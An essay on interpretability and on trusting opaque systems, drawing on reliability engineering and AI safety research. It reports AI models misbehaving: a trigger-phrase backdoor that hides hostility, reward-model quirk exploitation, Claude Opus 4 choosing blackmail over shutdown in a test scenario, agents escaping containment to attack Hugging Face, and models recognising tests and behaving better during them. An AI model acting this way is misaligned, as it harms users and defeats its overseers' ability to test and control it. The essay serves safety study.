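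To find the cause, they trained a model on the same code but had the user say it was for a class on computer security, and the effect disappeared. So the insecure code alone wasn't responsible, and the effect apparently depended on the code looking like a betrayal of the user. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. It then gave hostile answers only when the phrase was there, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

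The team found the effect by accident. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results very surprising. This is strong evidence that people who knew the data and the training method still couldn't meet the safe-intervention standard, even for a small change to a familiar model.

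Within months, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI offered a partial explanation. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare models before and after this kind of training, and found that one feature had become much more active. In ordinary text, this feature was most active on the words of morally dubious characters. Turning it up made a normal model give hostile answers, and turning it down made the affected models behave better. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was also enough to undo most of the damage. These findings came too late to warn Betley's team, but later teams can check for similar features.

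Lindsey and colleagues looked inside another model in which the effects of narrow training had spread to other behaviour. Researchers had trained it to exploit known quirks in the program that scores answers during training, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate. The model also exploited quirks it had never been rewarded for exploiting, such as higher scores for poems that end with a verse about the poem. Features for these quirks were active in every conversation with a user, whatever the subject. Suppressing them cut the chance of the extra verse from about 48 per cent to 12. When the model named chocolate as the best ingredient for a soup, most of the influence on that answer didn't pass through these features, but suppressing them still changed the answer to "vegetables".

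Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a second surprising result in 2025, which they call subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved owls and had it produce thousands of lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. Before this training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time; afterwards, it did so more than 60 per cent of the time. They then repeated the experiment with a model that had become hostile through training on insecure code, and filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The copy trained on the remaining numbers gave hostile or harmful answers to nearly 10 per cent of ordinary questions.

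It worked only when the two models had started from the same weights or very similar ones, and a short piece of mathematics suggests why. Suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount $\delta$. On any input, their outputs then differ by about $G\delta$, where $G$ says how the output depends on the weights. If training moves the student to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\eta\, G^{\top} G \delta$, with $\eta$ setting the size of the step. The part of this change that points towards the teacher is proportional to

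$$\delta \cdot G^{\top} G \delta = \lVert G\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

which can't be negative, whatever the input was. Imitating the teacher on lists of numbers therefore tends to pull the student's weights towards the teacher's in general, including whatever makes the teacher hostile. A student with quite different weights has a different $G$, and the argument fails.

The proof covers one small training step, but real training takes many. It also doesn't strictly apply to the owl experiment, since that teacher's preference came from an instruction and not from altered weights. Still, the experiments raise a practical concern, because a person could read every number in the training data and find nothing wrong with it.

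Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that training methods had mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. 1a3orn would expect both this and the ease with which Wang's team undid emergent misalignment. But people can only target failures they have noticed, and mitigating a failure may not remove it completely. The results of Betley and Cloud concern failures that nobody had identified beforehand. Together these studies suggest that people have a good deal of control over behaviour they can name, but know much less about what other behaviour comes with it.

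Understanding a model's internal computation may eventually help researchers choose how to train it. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if a model uses the same internal patterns for silent reasoning and for reporting, then changing what it would say if interrupted should also change how it behaves when uninterrupted. They trained a model to state ethical principles when it was interrupted and asked to reflect. As they predicted, its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted cases, which they hadn't trained. Most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the new patterns from the J-space.

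### How much understanding is this?

If Anyone Builds It, the supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, gives the most pessimistic answer, guessing that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. Yudkowsky applauded Transluce's demonstration but pointed out that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. The supplement compares findings about features to a biochemist's report that a protein may be linked to Parkinson's disease, which is far from knowing what the protein does. It mainly objects that the parts people understand, such as transistors, architecture and gradient descent, are at the wrong level of abstraction to explain what a model does.

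That is right about transistors and gradient descent. It fits the newer results less well, because "Texas" and "the sum ends in 5" are steps in an algorithm, which is the level people usually want. But these results cover very little of the model. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, also doubt that there is a single right level. Researchers can divide the same network into fewer, broader features or more numerous, finer ones, depending on the settings they choose, and many people in the field treat this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true parts. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the real level. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps people explain, predict and change what the network does. The addition features do well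 on that test, but only for addition.

Salvaggio thinks the mystery is partly a myth that suits the industry, since a product its makers can't control would look shoddy if it didn't inspire awe. He accepts that nobody can trace how the weights link one thing to another, but he rejects the idea that the black box contains moral reasoning. When Anthropic's testers gave Claude Opus 4 a story in which it could either blackmail an engineer or accept being shut down, 84 per cent of the texts it produced described blackmail. Salvaggio says this needs no special explanation, because the model produces text that fits its prompt, and what is common in the training data is common in the output.

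Salvaggio is right that the testers' staging matters and that awe is good for business, but his account of how models work is too simple. A model that only matched text to text wouldn't answer "Sacramento" when someone swaps one pattern of its internal activity during a question about Dallas. Betley's team trained a model on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, none of which was about enslaving people, so they couldn't have predicted that the model would talk about enslaving people by counting what was common in that data. Neither result shows that models reason morally.

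Horvitz and West argued in *Science* in June 2026 that understanding is falling behind. Their claim is about speed, so a list of successes can't refute it. The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared five months after the model did, and each graph explains the model's response to one prompt. The Jacobian lens is more encouraging, because researchers can use it on any prompt once they have calculated it for a model, and Gurnee and colleagues applied it to several of Anthropic's newer models. But the lens produces a list of words, which explains much less than a graph. Subliminal learning supports Horvitz and West more directly, since companies had been training models on the output of other models for years before anyone discovered that a preference for owls could pass between them in a list of numbers.

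## When is it safe to rely on a system nobody can explain?

Companies sell access to their models before anyone has explained them, and scientists have similarly relied on computer simulations for decades. Philosophers have asked whether this is reasonable. Engineers have worked out how much a clean test record can prove when lives depend on a program.

### Too many steps to check

The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know every element of it that is relevant to justifying the result. The process is essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible for the person to know all of those elements. A language model's forward pass easily meets this second definition. A model with 70 billion parameters performs roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions to produce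 one token, so checking one per second would take more than 4,000 years.

Humphreys thinks this is new in science, because before the 1940s nobody could hand the whole calculation from theory to prediction to a machine. He also distinguishes it from the division of labour among scientists. Somebody could vouch for each step in the physics article with 99 authors, but no group of people can check all the steps of a large simulation.

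Durán and Formanek (2018) point out in *Grounds for trust* that you don't have to recheck what you already understand. Someone who knows how a chip adds two numbers can treat each addition as a single step. But this helps less with a trained network than with a simulation. The steps of a simulation follow from equations that somebody has reasons to believe, so checking them would support the result. Checking all 140 billion steps of a forward pass would only confirm that the computer did the arithmetic correctly, which nobody doubted.

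A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber notes that people's minds are often opaque to each other and even to themselves, so it doesn't claim that this sort of opacity is unique to AI. It treats the problem as mainly practical, and weighs the value of a result against the effort of checking it. Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some of the opacity of simulations and machine learning doesn't come from the limits of the people studying them. If so, better training for those people won't remove it.

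### Trusting the process

Durán and Formanek accept that simulations are opaque but argue that people can still be justified in believing the results. They build on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup from a reliable espresso machine gives you reason to expect another tomorrow, while a lucky cup from a bad machine gives you very little. Under Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, even if nobody can follow its steps.

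They describe four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program really solves its equations, and validation checks its results against measurements.
- Robustness, which means that quite different models give the same result.
- The past successes and failures of the techniques that went into the simulation.
- The judgement of experts, which is rather weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic.

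Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness with a study by Marco Ajelli and colleagues, who simulated a flu epidemic in Italy with two models. One represented individual people, and the other represented regions and the travel between them. Both models put the epidemic's peak at nearly the same time. The regional model had 5 to 10 per cent more people catching flu, because it assumed that people mix more evenly than they do. Durán and Formanek conclude that researchers have good reason to believe the predicted timing.

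Julian Newman argues that opacity is a symptom of bad software engineering, because the modular structure of well-built software makes mistakes easy to find and correct. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also hides details on purpose, so that a programmer can use a module without knowing how the machine carries it out. Newman's advice is sound for programs that people write, but it doesn't apply to a trained network, because nobody divided the network into modules.

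Another objection is that the evidence of reliability needs to be reliable too. Goldman's theory doesn't require anyone to show that it is. Durán and Formanek require researchers to give reasons for trusting their methods of checking, but admit they can't say where the chain of reasons ends. The objection doesn't seem very damaging, because every science has the same problem.

Philosophers raise a more serious objection to all forms of reliabilism, called the generality problem. Any process belongs to many types, and some types are more reliable than others. A learned weather model may be reliable at forecasting next week's weather but not at forecasting storms stronger than any in its training data. To decide which track record applies to a coming storm, you need to know which differences between storms affect the model's accuracy, and you can't learn that from a long record of forecasting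 ordinary weather.

Computational reliabilism also loses some of its best evidence for trained networks. Durán and Formanek rank verification and validation above expert judgement, but a language model has no equations it's supposed to solve, so there is little to verify. They say much of their account extends to other uses of computers if the right methods are available, but for a trained network those methods are mostly testing.

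### Three billion hours

The $3/n$ rule for rare side effects in drug trials also applies to hours of operation. If a system fails at a steady rate and has run for $T$ hours without failing, the 95 per cent upper bound on that rate is about $3/T$ failures an hour. A system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of running that long without failing. Civil aviation usually limits catastrophic failures to one in a billion hours. To support that figure by testing alone, you would need 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one unit running day and night.

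The limit may sound excessive, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They also give a simple rule for what to expect after a clean run. If you start with no opinion about a program and watch it run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours is

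$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, you can be 91 per cent confident that it will get through the next 100, but only 50 per cent confident that it will get through the next 1,000.

Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) used data from a program that failed on 98 per cent of inputs after programmers removed one bug, and on 0.08 per cent after they removed six. They extended the trend to one failure in a billion ten-hour flights and estimated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini mention data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

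Testing is much more useful for less demanding claims. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same calculation for self-driving cars. About 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so self-driving cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour could cover that distance in twelve and a half years. Injuries are common enough that researchers can compare injury rates much sooner. Waymo's cars have since driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver, and published comparisons so far show far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

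### Arguing from the design

Engineers need evidence beyond testing before they can rely on a plane's flight controls. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if you want an even chance of a million hours without failure, and can test for only a thousand, you have to more or less believe before you start that the system will run for a million hours without failing. This leaves open what evidence could justify that belief.

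In engineering outside software, a system's design often gives good reason to rely on it. A bridge that bears ten tonnes will also bear nine, so engineers can build it stronger than it needs to be and trust it with ordinary traffic. But a program that correctly handles the numbers 8 and 10 may still fail on 9. Engineers can also keep a program simple and change a trusted design only a little at a time, but nobody knows how to measure how similar two programs are, so they can't measure how small a change is. A mathematical proof covers only a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

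A good record with a method of writing software doesn't settle the matter either. If a company has used a method on $n$ projects and all of them met the standard, someone who started with no opinion should put the chance that the next will meet it at

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After ten successes, that leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next project falls short. Littlewood and Strigini found that all these kinds of evidence together couldn't establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli called the situation "a terrible bind", because people wanted to use computers for critical jobs but had no feasible way to show that the computers were reliable enough.

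The worse a software failure would be, the more evidence aviation regulators want about how the developers worked. They don't ask for a measured failure rate. For the most critical software, developers must trace every requirement to the code that meets it, and trace the code back to the requirements. They must also show by testing that each condition in a decision can change that decision's outcome. This has worked well, though the 737 MAX showed that software can meet its specification and still cause a crash.

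These methods don't suit machine learning. The code that runs a neural network is short, and a tester can run every line without learning much about how the network behaves, because that depends on the weights. No particular weight corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise a runway in fog".

The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap for AI in 2024 that treats systems that have finished learning separately from those that keep learning in service, and proposes starting with low-risk uses to gain experience. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has gone into more detail, in guidance from 2024 and a formal proposal from November 2025. This work covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Developers have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and monitor the system in use. The agency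 also wants explanations that suit the people who use the system or investigate its failures, but these are much less than a full account of the network's internal computation.

### When a record is enough

These rules partly reflect the assumptions behind the $3/T$ calculation. If those assumptions hold, a long enough record can provide much of the assurance that a mechanistic explanation would.

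A system nobody can explain is safe to rely on only if it is used in conditions similar to those in which it was tested. In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket flew with guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket gained horizontal speed faster, so a number in the program became too large for the space set aside for it, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. A thousand more successful Ariane 4 flights wouldn't have revealed the problem. It's hard even to say which tests would be representative for a language model that anyone can use for anything.

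The system also has to stay the same. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the Bell system's telephone switches in the US reportedly met a limit of three minutes' lost service a year until 15 January 1990, when a mistake in a recent software update caused a large outage. They warn that a bad fix can do unlimited damage, so a cautious engineer would want a long run without failures after every fix. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a little further training can have effects as wide as those Betley's team found.

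Failures have to be independent, especially when people rely on a backup. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in a million runs, and the system uses the majority's answer. If the failures are independent, two or more versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program, versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

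Part of the reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Say that 1 input in 100 is hard, and that each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on no others. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If two versions failed independently, they would fail together on 1 input in a million, but they really do so on

$$0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0001$$

or 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Using one language model to check another has the same weakness, especially if they learned from similar data. Tests can overlap too, since a thousand rewordings of one question are worth much less than a thousand different questions.

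The harm from each failure has to be limited, and preferably reversible. A spam filter that has handled 3,000 genuine emails without losing any may still lose 1 in 1,000. That's tolerable because you can find the lost emails in the junk folder, but the same record wouldn't justify letting a program open the gates of a dam. If the worst possible loss is $C$, the average loss per use could be as high as $3C/n$ after $n$ uses without a failure, so a clean record gives little reassurance when nobody can put a limit on $C$. People can sometimes set the limit themselves, as the staff at Northwick Park could have done by giving TGN1412 to one man first, but then they are relying on the limit as well as the record. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face despite measures meant to contain them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that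 the company shouldn't rely only on sandboxing (isolating a model from other systems).

Finally, the system has to behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official laboratory test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and turned on the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed.

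### Models that recognise a test

It's possible to estimate how much a record is worth if a system sometimes recognises tests. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a fraction $q$ of real cases. It recognises a fraction $r$ of the tests and always behaves well in those, but treats the rest like real use. After $n$ tests with no misbehaviour, the upper bound is

$$q \le \frac{3}{(1-r)\,n}$$

If $r$ is 0.9, then 3,000 clean tests count as only 300, and the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If $r$ is 1, you learn nothing about $q$ from the tests.

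A model could do this deliberately. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) is about systems that hide their true capabilities and aims while pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. But a model could also do it without any plan to deceive, if it learned in training that a certain style of prompt calls for careful behaviour.

Published figures on how often models recognise tests measure different things. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an 83 per cent chance of rating a randomly chosen test higher than a randomly chosen real transcript, compared with 92 per cent for people. This result doesn't show how often models recognise tests without being asked. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that about 13 per cent of Claude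 Sonnet 4.5's transcripts from one set of automated tests included a remark by the model that it might be in a test. In February 2026 Apollo found so many such remarks from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that it didn't think its tests could provide much evidence about the model's alignment without substantial further work.

None of these figures is $r$, because a model can recognise a test without saying so, or mention the possibility and behave no differently. But experiments suggest that recognition affects behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo found in 2025 that models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning mentioned that they were being tested, and that changing this reasoning changed how often they took such actions. When Anthropic suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests.

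### Does anyone need to look inside?

Anthropic's experiment is a good argument for internal evidence, because it gave the testers some idea of how much the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test, which they couldn't have learned from more tests of the same kind. Internal evidence might also supply the well-founded prior belief that Littlewood and Strigini say is needed when the record is short. If researchers knew which steps produce a behaviour, they could work out where it is likely to fail before it does. OpenAI already uses some evidence of this kind. Its monitoring includes programs that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

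People who doubt that internal evidence is necessary can also cite the Volkswagen case. Researchers working with West Virginia University found the excess pollution by measuring it on the road, without having to read the code. AI companies can likewise monitor their models in ordinary use, limit what the models can access, and check their output, as Kapoor suggests. Internal methods need testing too, and researchers can test them only on kinds of misbehaviour they already know how to produce. For most prompts, attribution graphs still don't give a satisfying explanation.

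If an internal check catches 90 per cent of a model's failures, and the failures it misses are unrelated to those the tests miss, it lowers a bound on the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. That is a useful improvement, but still far from one in a billion. At present, then, internal evidence can strengthen a case for relying on a model but isn't enough by itself.

Whether a good record is enough depends on how the model is used. A company that uses a model to sort its emails can rely on a good record and correct the mistakes. Testing in real use, like the road test that caught Volkswagen, is less satisfactory for a model that could do serious harm, because the harm may have started by the time anyone sees the model misbehave. Developers of such a model have to either show that they have limited the harm it can do or find evidence that doesn't depend on the model behaving in tests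 as it would in real use.

Some researchers want companies to combine all this evidence in a safety case. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* defines this as a report that makes a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Such reports are common in aviation and nuclear power. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, argues that these reports can help show decision-makers that an AI system is safe, though questions remain about how to write them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), says the debate about using them for the most advanced AI is still young.

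On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful actions. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and admits that it's hard to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges as models become more capable.

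Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would track whether models recognise tests and set levels at which this would block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The programs that grade a model wouldn't see its step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide what it is thinking. Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports. The proposal covers training but not what happens after a company puts the model to use. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases.

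The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the proposal would be enough, but thought that carrying it out in full would be a vast improvement on current practice. Much of the evidence would come from monitoring, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI finds its models harder to monitor as they become more capable. OpenAI has since suggested setting limits on capability, and letting developers pass the first only if they can show that they can still monitor their models.

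Safety cases have also failed in industries with much more experience of them. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that expensive analyses that claim accidents are extremely improbable are often wrong, though not through malice. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review later found that its safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had been flying for more than 30 years.
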